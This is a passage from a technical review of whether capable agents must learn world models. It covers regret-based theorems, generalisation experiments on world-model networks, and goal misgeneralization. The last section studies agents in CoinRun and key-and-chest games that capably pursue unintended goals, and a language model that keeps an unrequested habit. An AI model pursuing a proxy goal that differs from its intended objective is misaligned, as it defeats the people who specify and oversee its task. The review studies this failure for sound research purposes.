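The second term doesn't shrink as N grows, and it stays above δ̄ for every choice of γ. An example shows that no better proof could remove it. Suppose a robot in the 20-state building always bets on "at most k", as if no transition ever happened. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states sum to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. When N is large, the robot's bets about a transition with probability p are wrong for roughly a fraction p of the thresholds, so its average regret is about 0.05. The recovered model is all zeros, which gives it an average error of 0.05.

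So a robot can achieve about 95% of the best possible performance on these bets while knowing nothing about the building. In a building with a thousand states, the figure would be 99.9%. Most transitions there are rare or impossible, so an average that counts every transition equally mostly tests whether the agent expects unlikely transitions not to happen.

Lu and colleagues instead keep the ceiling but apply it to bets about one transition at a time. If the agent's regret on those bets is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

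1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For a door that opens half the time and a regret of 0.1, this gives 0.037 with a hundred attempts, while the original theorem gives 0.053. With a thousand attempts, this gives 0.032 and the original theorem gives 0.017. The bets used by Lu and colleagues compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1, which are almost equally likely when r/N is near the true success rate. A robot with some regret can therefore choose wrongly over a range of r that grows in proportion to N, which leaves an error that more attempts can't remove.

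A larger drawback is that their method for deciding which transitions qualify checks the agent's choices against the true probability. An auditor must already know how often the door opens to test whether the robot knows it, so the method doesn't help anyone learn about the door from the robot.

Lu and colleagues tried the method in a simulated maze with 625 cells. They put a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. Since they had built the agent to plan with its own incomplete model, the experiment shows that the check can find the gaps in a model, but not that every agent's failures come from such gaps. They also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different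 environment in which the same behaviour would be competent, so its failures alone don't show what it believes.

### Agents that randomise

A robot that flips a coin to choose its first move has at least half the best achievable chance of winning each bet. Its regret therefore never exceeds 0.5, however deep the goals, even though its choices don't depend on p. A robot that never randomises can't keep its regret this low while ignoring p, because always choosing the same side would make it fail almost completely on some of the bets.

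This is why Cifuentes requires δ to be below one half in a version of the theorem that allows random choices. The investigator now looks at which first move the robot is more likely to make. If its regret is at most 0.2, for instance, it must favour the better alternative whenever that alternative has more than a 62.5% chance of success. The error in the resulting estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

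L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. With p at 0.3 and a hundred attempts, the bound is 0.11 for a regret of 0.4 and 0.165 for a regret of 0.49. For an agent that never randomises, the original theorem gives about 0.06 in both cases. The investigator must also repeat every bet many times from the same starting point to estimate how often the robot makes each choice, unless they can read the probabilities directly from the policy.

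Randomising can let an agent do reasonably well with less exact knowledge of its environment, although it must still learn something about the environment if its regret is below one half. Cifuentes compares this with testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomised test uses fairly simple number theory while the corresponding deterministic method relies on deeper results.

### Agents that can't see everything

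Cifuentes proves that the version of the theorem for randomising agents holds with the same error bound even if the agent, such as a robot with a broken camera, gets only partial information about the state, or none at all.

Even a blind robot can wander back to the door between pushes, and its best first move still depends on p. So one that bets well must have information about the door from somewhere, such as its training.

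The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the building, so the robot can win a bet without being able to tell that it has won. If the goals were about what the robot observes, and every place looked the same to it, its success would not depend on p, so an optimal robot would not need to know p. Cifuentes also warns that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be the best way back. Both caveats matter in practice because people usually want tasks done by a deadline and judge success by what they can observe.

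When goals are about observations, hidden facts can also obscure the true probabilities. Suppose two doors look identical, but one opens 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the robot is equally likely to be at either. Its chance of getting through on the first push is 50%, which is not the true probability for either door. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so low regret can't always identify the transition probabilities.

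Nayebi's Theorem 2 instead concerns yes-or-no bets about future observations. If the agent's average regret is δ̄, and a fraction q of the bets have a margin of at least γ, then on those bets it gives the wrong answer with an average probability of at most

δ̄/(qc).

If an agent's average regret is 0.02 and half of its bets have a favourite with at least a 75% chance, it can pick the wrong side in at most 6% of the bets with such a favourite. It must therefore predict clear outcomes well, but recovering the probabilities themselves requires lotteries with known odds.

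An agent also needs memory when relevant facts are hidden. Suppose the robot is waiting for a lift on the second floor and may have passed an out-of-order notice downstairs. The lift comes 10% of the time if there was a notice and 90% of the time if there wasn't, but the waiting area looks the same either way. A robot that has forgotten whether it saw the notice must bet with the same odds in both cases. Whatever odds it chooses, its regret averages 0.44 over the two cases.

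Theorem 5 in Nayebi's paper generalises this example. If an agent's memory merges pairs of histories that require opposite answers, its average regret is at least c/2 times the fraction of tests on which such a conflict arises. So the agent can't forget the notice and still have low regret if it has to bet on the lift often enough. But if only one test in a hundred is about the lift, forgetting adds just 0.0044 to its average regret, and if no test is about the lift, forgetting adds nothing.

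### Steps that the agent can't undo

The original proof requires the robot to return to the door after every push, which a single irreversible step can prevent.

Suppose the door opens 30% of the time and leads to a fire escape from which the robot can't get back inside. The investigator offers the usual bets on ten pushes. Once the robot gets through, it can't push again, so it can complete ten pushes only if the first nine fail. Two outcomes remain possible:

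- All ten pushes fail, with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028.
- Nine pushes fail and the tenth succeeds, with a probability of 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.012.

At k = 0 the robot chooses between these two outcomes, so its choice shows only that p is below one half. For every larger k, "more than k" successes is impossible and the robot chooses "at most k" whatever p is, so ten pushes reveal no more than one would.

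The investigator can recover some of the lost information by giving the robot simpler goals. One of Cifuentes's bets on streaks offers a choice between a single success and s failures in a row, and neither option requires the robot to come back from the fire escape. When s = 3, an optimal robot chooses the failures, which have a probability of 0.343, over the success, which has a probability of 0.3. When s = 4, it chooses the success, because the probability of the failures falls to 0.240. From these two choices, the investigator can infer that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. This works only for doors that open less than half the time, because for the others the investigator would need streaks of successes.

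Lottery bets avoid the problem in both cases because each involves a single push. Nayebi notes that they need no further assumptions about how the environment develops. But the agent must be competent at comparing the door with lotteries, which is a different ability from completing long errands.

The assumption that probabilities stay fixed matters for a similar reason. Suppose a door opens half the time for the first five pushes and one time in ten for the next five. The probability of at most 2 successes is 0.36, and the probability of at most 3 is 0.66. An optimal robot therefore switches at k = 3, as it does for a door that always opens 30% of the time. The investigator would conclude that p is about 0.3, although the door never has that probability of opening.

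Counting the door's wear as part of the state would make a worn door and a new door different states, each with its own fixed probabilities. But if the wear is permanent, the robot can never return to the new door, which violates the requirement that every state remain reachable. Estimates from lottery bets made before each push would track the change, because each estimate applies only to the next push.

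### New goals and new environments

The results so far vary the agent's goals in a fixed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead fixes the agent's objective and varies the environment. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment of variables that influence each other. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The change might set a variable to a fixed value, or shift its values by a rule that ignores the other variables.

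Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of them, an investigator can recover a causal model of the environment from its decisions. The model covers every variable that affects the agent's objective, including which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities. To extract it, the investigator mixes changes in different proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent's decision switches, as with the bets on the door. When the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

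One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

The theorem has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might affect how widely outcomes vary but not their average, so changing the variable never changes the best decision. A more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision can't influence the environment, which excludes a robot that moves around a building. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

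The agent must still cope with a very wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer of them to reveal a less complete causal model, but they don't prove how much such an agent would have to know.

Richens and colleagues later compared the two kinds of theorem and concluded that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Their argument uses a state with two parts, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they generally don't reveal whether X influences Y or Y influences X.

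For example, suppose the storeroom has a light and a lock. At each step, whatever the robot does, there is a 40% chance that the light is on and the lock open, a 40% chance that the light is off and the lock shut, and a 10% chance of each of the other two combinations. A robot that knows these figures can plan for any goal involving the storeroom. But the figures are equally consistent with the light controlling the lock and the lock controlling the light.

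Now someone removes the bulb. If the light controls the lock, the lock will be open only 20% of the time. If the lock controls the light, it will still be open 50% of the time. Suppose the robot could also get its parcel from a colleague, who is available 35% of the time. In the first building it should go to the colleague, and in the second it should go to the storeroom. A robot could be optimal at every goal in the undisturbed building without knowing which choice to make.

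Transition probabilities include some causal knowledge, because they give the effects of the robot's own actions. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the red and blue doors each open half the time, and the robot has just pushed the red door without success. If a shared timer always unlocks exactly one of them, the blue door would certainly have opened had the robot pushed it instead. If the doors work independently, it would have opened with probability one half. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the robot doesn't need to know which case it is in to bet on future pushes, one door at a time.

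## Whether learned world models hold outside the training distribution

Experiments can show whether what a trained system has learned stays accurate when the situation changes.

Suppose a robot learns to predict events in its building from recordings of deliveries to the storeroom. It could learn a correct general model, which gives the effect of every action in every place. It could learn a local model, which is right about the actions in the recordings and unreliable elsewhere. Or it could learn rules such as "after the corridor comes the storeroom", which fit the recordings without relating actions to their effects. All three predict ordinary deliveries equally well, so we need other tests to tell them apart.

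| Test | General model | Local model | Rules with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual action in a familiar place | right | right | right |
| Another action, where the recordings show several | right | right | usually wrong |
| A familiar action in a familiar place, but never recorded there | right | unreliable | usually wrong |

### New goals for familiar states and actions

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran many tests of the last kind. They studied systems with an explicit world model, in which a network predicts the result of a sequence of actions and a planner searches for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The networks learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour in four simulated tasks, including Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

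The researchers then set eight new tasks in the same simulators. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions, angles and actions in the new tasks were individually within the range of the training data, but the combinations were rare.

Some networks worked from images, while others received the true positions and angles and so couldn't fail by misreading an image. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the eight networks.

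| Network | Input | Push-T (training) | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Insert-Peg (training) | Extract-Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | images | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | images | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| DINO-WM | images | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 11.3 |
| AdaLN predictor | true state | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 16.7 |

In Stack-T, the agent has to lay the block across the target the other way up. In Extract-Peg, a robot arm has to pull a peg out of a box after training on recordings of an arm putting one in.

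The network given the true state always succeeded at Avoid-T, so recordings of pushing were enough to learn how the agent moves when it isn't touching anything. This supports the view that narrow training can produce broader knowledge. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM learned from the same kind of recordings and mostly failed, so their failures probably come at least partly from how they represent images of unfamiliar arrangements.

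Tasks that required contact with an object were harder even when the networks received the true state as input. The three networks with this input had one-step prediction errors 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as large on Avoid-T. One would expect this pattern from models that are accurate for free movement but only locally accurate for contact.

These ratios are a little misleading because the errors on Push-T were tiny. Even after the 476-fold increase, the mean squared error was only about 0.002. A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions, since a task can be harder to plan even with perfect predictions. But the failures can't come from pursuing the wrong goal, because the planner receives each new goal explicitly. In the video game CoinRun, by contrast, an agent trained to fetch a coin learned to run to the end of the level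 instead.

These results have little bearing on whether competence requires a model, because engineers built a predictive model into every system. They do show that a network trained as a world model can fail to become a general one.

### What recordings of an expert leave out

Nam and colleagues explain how this can happen. An expert's action usually depends on the situation, so one can write it as a = π(s). A network that learns from the expert's recordings can then settle on

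T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s)),

where T gives the true effect of an action. The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so the network predicts what happens after the expert's usual action, whatever action it receives as input. Its error on the recordings is zero.

For example, suppose the person making deliveries always pushes the storeroom door on reaching it, and the door opens 30% of the time. A network can fit the recordings perfectly by predicting a 30% chance of being in the storeroom next, whatever the action. If a planner uses this network to predict what would happen if the robot turned round instead, the answer is still 30%. The predictions therefore give the planner no basis for preferring to push the door.

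Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with each of nine others, and measuring how much LeWorldModel's internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less where the expert nearly always took the same action. In Push-T, this included places far from the block, where the expert heads towards it. A planner needs predictions that depend on the action, though low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

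More recordings of the same kind may not help. Yu (2026) proves this in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* with an example that has one decision and two actions. An office version of the example has an expert who always takes the lift, which scores ½. The ramp would score 1 in one building and 0 in another, but nobody takes it, so recordings from the two buildings are identical.

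A robot that has only the recordings must behave the same way in both buildings. If it takes the ramp with probability p, it falls short of the best score by (1 − p)/2 in the first building and by p/2 in the second. The larger shortfall is at least ¼ for every p, and it is ½ for a robot that copies the expert. A robot that can try the ramp once can tell which building it is in and reduce its shortfall to 0.

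Yu calls these differences regret. Measured as a fraction of the best achievable score, as elsewhere in this report, the two regrets are (1 − p)/2 and p. On this measure, the robot can guarantee a regret of at most one third by taking the ramp a third of the time (p = 1/3).

Recordings can mislead even when they include every action. Suppose a caretaker unlocks the storeroom on half the days and tells the expert by radio. The expert presses a green button on those days and a red button on the others. The recordings leave out the radio, and they show the door always opening after green and never after red. They would look the same whether the green button opens the door or the buttons do nothing and the door opens because the caretaker has unlocked it. A robot that always pressed green would get in every day in the first case and half the time in the second.

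Predicting the future doesn't solve this problem by itself. Some robots use a world-action model, which predicts a future outcome y from the history h and then infers which action a goes with it. If such a model learns the recordings perfectly and samples from its own predictions, it chooses actions with probability

Σ_y p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h).

This is how often the expert chose each action, so the robot behaves as if it had copied the expert directly. Its forecasts are accurate for the futures the expert tends to bring about. Yu shows that the same learned probabilities can support proper planning, but only if the recordings include the relevant actions and everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome.

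Yu's proof assumes unlimited recordings and perfect training, so the limits come from the recordings themselves. A real robot could get the missing information from other data or from its own trials. Without either, it can be right about the ramp only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the building.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well without learning the law that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted the next positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

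They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to report the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its answers for the remaining positions were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

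A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the orbits contain little information about that factor in the law. Distance is a fairer test because halving it should quadruple the force, but three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

The network predicted the next state accurately on its training distribution, so it did well there by the definition of a world model used here. Nobody acts on the planets, so it had no effects of actions to learn. But it had not learned a law that carried over to a related question. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaved as if it had a separate set of rules for each task. However, their test measures what a network learns easily from a few new examples, so it could miss knowledge that the network has but can't readily reuse.

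Part of the failure came from how the experiment represented space. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's codes had an R² of 0.86. A network with a distorted representation of position will struggle to work out distances.

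Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits, using ordinary numerical coordinates. They added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each network received. They then measured how well they could decode the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from each network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
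|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A standard approximation explains the first row. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The last term comes from gravity, so a network with only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did, and this gave more accurate long forecasts.

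Both methods work for undisturbed orbits. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would be misleading, while the formula above would work again as soon as both positions it uses came from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute forces will generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

The experiment shows that the same narrow task can lead to either kind of knowledge. The researchers got the more general law by limiting the network's memory, so an investigator can't tell from the training task alone which kind a network has.

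### A street map learned from taxi rides

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering.

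The first network seemed to have learned the city's layout, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing its turn with a random legal one. The table gives the percentage of rides that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
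| Trained on random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Nearly all of both networks' turns were legal in ordinary use, but that is weak evidence that either had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

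They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same turns from there. The network trained on random wandering passed about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes about a tenth of the time. The researchers drew the map implied by the first network's rides, and it included impossible streets. They concluded that even this network had not come close to learning the true map.

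That conclusion now looks wrong for the network trained on random wandering. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internal activity and found a nearly complete map. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict from the activity where a given turn would lead, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had held back for testing.

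The network also used this map. The researchers changed its internal record of the taxi's position to a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of intersections, it chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

The network's mistakes came largely from losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position weakens, and another can take over. This situation is very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures, but the remaining 28% may have other causes.

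The network trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same internal measures. The researchers could reliably identify its position at only 13% of intersections, and 24% of their predictions about where a turn would lead were correct. The network did represent the rough direction of the destination, which fits the view that narrow training produces a partial model.

This network was smaller and was trained on fewer rides, which could also explain the difference. But a network as large as the one trained on random wandering scored only 17% and 12% after training on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes. Among the networks trained on random wandering, a much smaller one scored nearly as well as the large one. The variety of the rides therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network, though the random-wandering data also included three times as many rides as the varied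 shortest routes.

A wrong turn alone doesn't show whether a system lacks an accurate map or has one but has lost track of its position. To tell these apart, an investigator has to find what seems to be the system's internal record of its position, change it, and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

### Board rules or many local rules

Researchers have had a similar dispute about a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games. The transformer learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board or the rules.

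Li and colleagues decoded the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a legal game, which is strong evidence that what the network had learned extended beyond its training games.

"Emergent World Representations" also trained a network on Othello games, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on ordinary games, including ones with the missing opening, the network predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It could not have memorised the missing games, though many of their positions probably resemble positions in the games it was trained on.

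Training data also mattered in a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which compared a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. The random-game network recognised when different openings led to the same board, and played almost perfectly when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The championship network usually failed to recognise matching boards, and its play failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. Championship players try to play only good moves, so their games cover much less of what the rules allow.

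Further training on new tasks raised doubts about the first kind of network. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks on small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that reasons in terms of boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board. The pretrained transformer did this 70% of the time, as did a transformer that had not been pretrained on Othello. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

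Networks trained on Othello may group boards by which moves are legal next. jylin04 and colleagues (2024) found that an Othello network's calculations resembled a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. One such rule might be that a square is occupied if someone has played there.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A collection of local rules might work out the board correctly only in common positions, or it might do so in every position, which would make it a general model by the definition used here, even if the rules were untidy. Li and colleagues' edits to impossible boards directly test whether the rules work beyond common positions, while learning a new task also depends on whether the network can reuse what it knows.

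The taxi network is evidence that a model can group positions by their legal moves and still have a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that it has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, and that this makes it more robust. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its true position from its record of recent positions.

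### How far people generalise a new force

Experiments on human movement have asked the same question since the 1990s. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics During Learning of a Motor Task*, had people make 10-centimetre reaches while holding the handle of a robot arm. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity v:

f = Bv, where B = [−10.1, −11.2; −11.2, 11.1] newton-seconds per metre.

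A hand moving right at 0.4 metres per second would feel a push of about 6 newtons, backwards and to the left. The force bent the paths of people's movements at first, but with practice the paths became nearly straight again.

People achieved this by learning to predict the force. They could also have done it by stiffening their arms, which would take no knowledge of the force, so the researchers tested for this by switching the force off without warning. A stiff arm would have kept moving straight, but people's hands curved in roughly the opposite direction to their first attempts, because they were still compensating for the missing push.

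People made the same errors in a part of the workspace where they had never felt the force, which ruled out a lookup table linking each visited place to the force felt there. But the pattern of errors indicated that they had generalised in terms of their joints and muscles, not directions in the room.

Predictions tied to the joints can differ greatly from predictions tied to the room. If a person's whole arm rotates 90° at the shoulder, a prediction tied to the joints rotates with it, and B becomes [11.1, 11.2; 11.2, −10.1]. For the same movement to the right, the person would now expect a push forwards and to the right. If the force stayed the same in room coordinates, the expected push would be almost opposite to the actual one. A model can therefore generalize well beyond its training data and still be wrong there.

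Gandolfo, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi (1996), in *Motor Learning by Field Approximation*, found that people learned to compensate for a force where they had felt it and at neighbouring locations, but the compensation fell off smoothly and quickly with distance. If people had relied on a lookup table, the compensation would have stopped abruptly at the edge of the training area, and if they had relied on a fully general model, it would not have declined at all.

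## What goal misgeneralization shows about the agent's world model

Some narrowly trained agents run, jump and find their way as well outside their training distribution as they did in training, but they head for the wrong place. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It is puzzling because, if narrow training produces a model that is valid only on-distribution, one might expect the agent's skills to fade off-distribution, as people's compensation for the robot arm's force did.

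### Two ways to fail

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an agent's intended objective, the reward it trained on, from its behavioural objective, the reward it appears to pursue in a new environment. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on the intended objective because it capably pursues the behavioural one, whereas in a capability failure it no longer does anything sensible. The paper says that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward. On that reading, goal misgeneralization is evidence that the agent's world model still works even though its goal is wrong.

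Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little more training or a suitable prompt would make it good at the task much faster than learning from scratch. They attribute a goal to an agent if it does some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

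One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually by following a partner that knew it. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles, kept losing reward at wrong spheres, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

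### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or takes 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many computer-generated levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

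An agent that always runs right will pick up some coins by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running past it, so its small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the score might have thought the agent was trying to get the coin but wasn't very good at it.

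When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it.

### Three explanations for one behaviour

At least three kinds of agent would run past the coin:

- One has the wrong goal and a sound model. It is trying to reach the right-hand end and knows how to get there.
- Another has the right goal and a false belief. It is trying to get the coin but takes the coin to be at the end, perhaps because it doesn't recognise a coin anywhere else.
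- A third has only a habit, such as running right and jumping when something is in the way. It has neither a goal nor a model.

False beliefs alone can misdirect an agent. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. Most of these agents accepted targets that were impossible to reach, and they performed significantly better once they had a component that estimated whether a target was feasible.

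Further tests could separate the three explanations.

| Test | Wrong goal, sound model | Right goal, false belief | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the end and finds no coin | stays there | looks elsewhere, if it can revise its belief | keeps pushing right |
| The only way to the end starts by going left | takes the detour | takes the detour | runs into the obstacle |
| Someone edits the agent's internal record of where the coin is | still goes to the end | goes to the new position | keeps running right |

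Langosco and colleagues ran something close to the first test by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right. This is evidence against the agent having a goal of reaching the wall or believing that the coin is beside it. It is equally consistent with a goal of moving right and a habit of moving right. The agent's failure to turn back is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because its network had no memory and so couldn't register that it had just passed the coin's usual place.

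The agent also had a critic, which estimated future reward during training. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. These estimates seem to rule out the coin as the agent's goal, but they are a poor guide to what the agent was pursuing, because the critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, while the other part sent the agent straight through it.

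A maze experiment comes closer to the second test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to that corner through new mazes. A fixed habit of going up and right would have left it stuck in dead ends, so it must have learned something better, though this could still have been a large set of local rules.

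In another game studied by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to pursue keys, but it might equally have been pursuing chests and falsely believed that every key would open one. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent with an accurate world model would not have done this whatever its goal was, so in this case the agent's world model was also wrong.

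A false belief is sometimes an implausible explanation for misgeneralized behavior. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model, ten examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asked the user for both values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was and then answered 8. This is more likely to reflect a goal or habit of asking at least one question before answering than ignorance about the number 6.

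Langosco and colleagues also proposed a statistical test for whether an agent is pursuing any goal. The test compares the probability of the agent's path if it were heading for some square of a maze with the path's probability under an arbitrary fixed policy. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times as probable if the agent was heading for a square as it was under an arbitrary policy. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new place, the estimated chance of goal-directed behaviour was 7%.

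This test can distinguish competent pursuit of a goal from the habits of a broken agent, but it can't distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. It assumes that the maze's true layout is known and is used to infer which square the agent is heading for. A mouse that wants to reach the corner and a mouse that wrongly expects cheese there take the same path, so they get the same result.

### Why the skills survive

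The test levels differed from the training levels in where the coin was. Moving the coin doesn't alter how far the agent jumps or what happens when it touches lava, so nearly every transition the agent needed to run to the end was familiar. A model accurate only for familiar transitions would have been good enough to get there.

An agent should lose a skill when a change affects something the skill depends on. This happened when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, and Langosco and colleagues used a change in image contrast to illustrate capability failure in CoinRun. But both changes interfere with what the agent sees, so they don't test its knowledge of the game's dynamics. A better test would change the strength of gravity and leave the image as it is.

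Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one during training but not afterwards. CoinRun met both, because its levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Since goal misgeneralization tends to come from training that is broad in most respects and narrow in one, it is poor evidence that narrow training in general leads to a broad world model.

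Training can be narrow because its episodes are short. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a grid where they gained a point for each apple, lost a point for each collision with a monster, and could collect shields for protection. A colliding monster and shield destroyed each other, so in long episodes the monsters often ran out. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. The first agent may have valued shields for their own sake or acted as if there would always be another monster.

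### When training can't tell two goals apart

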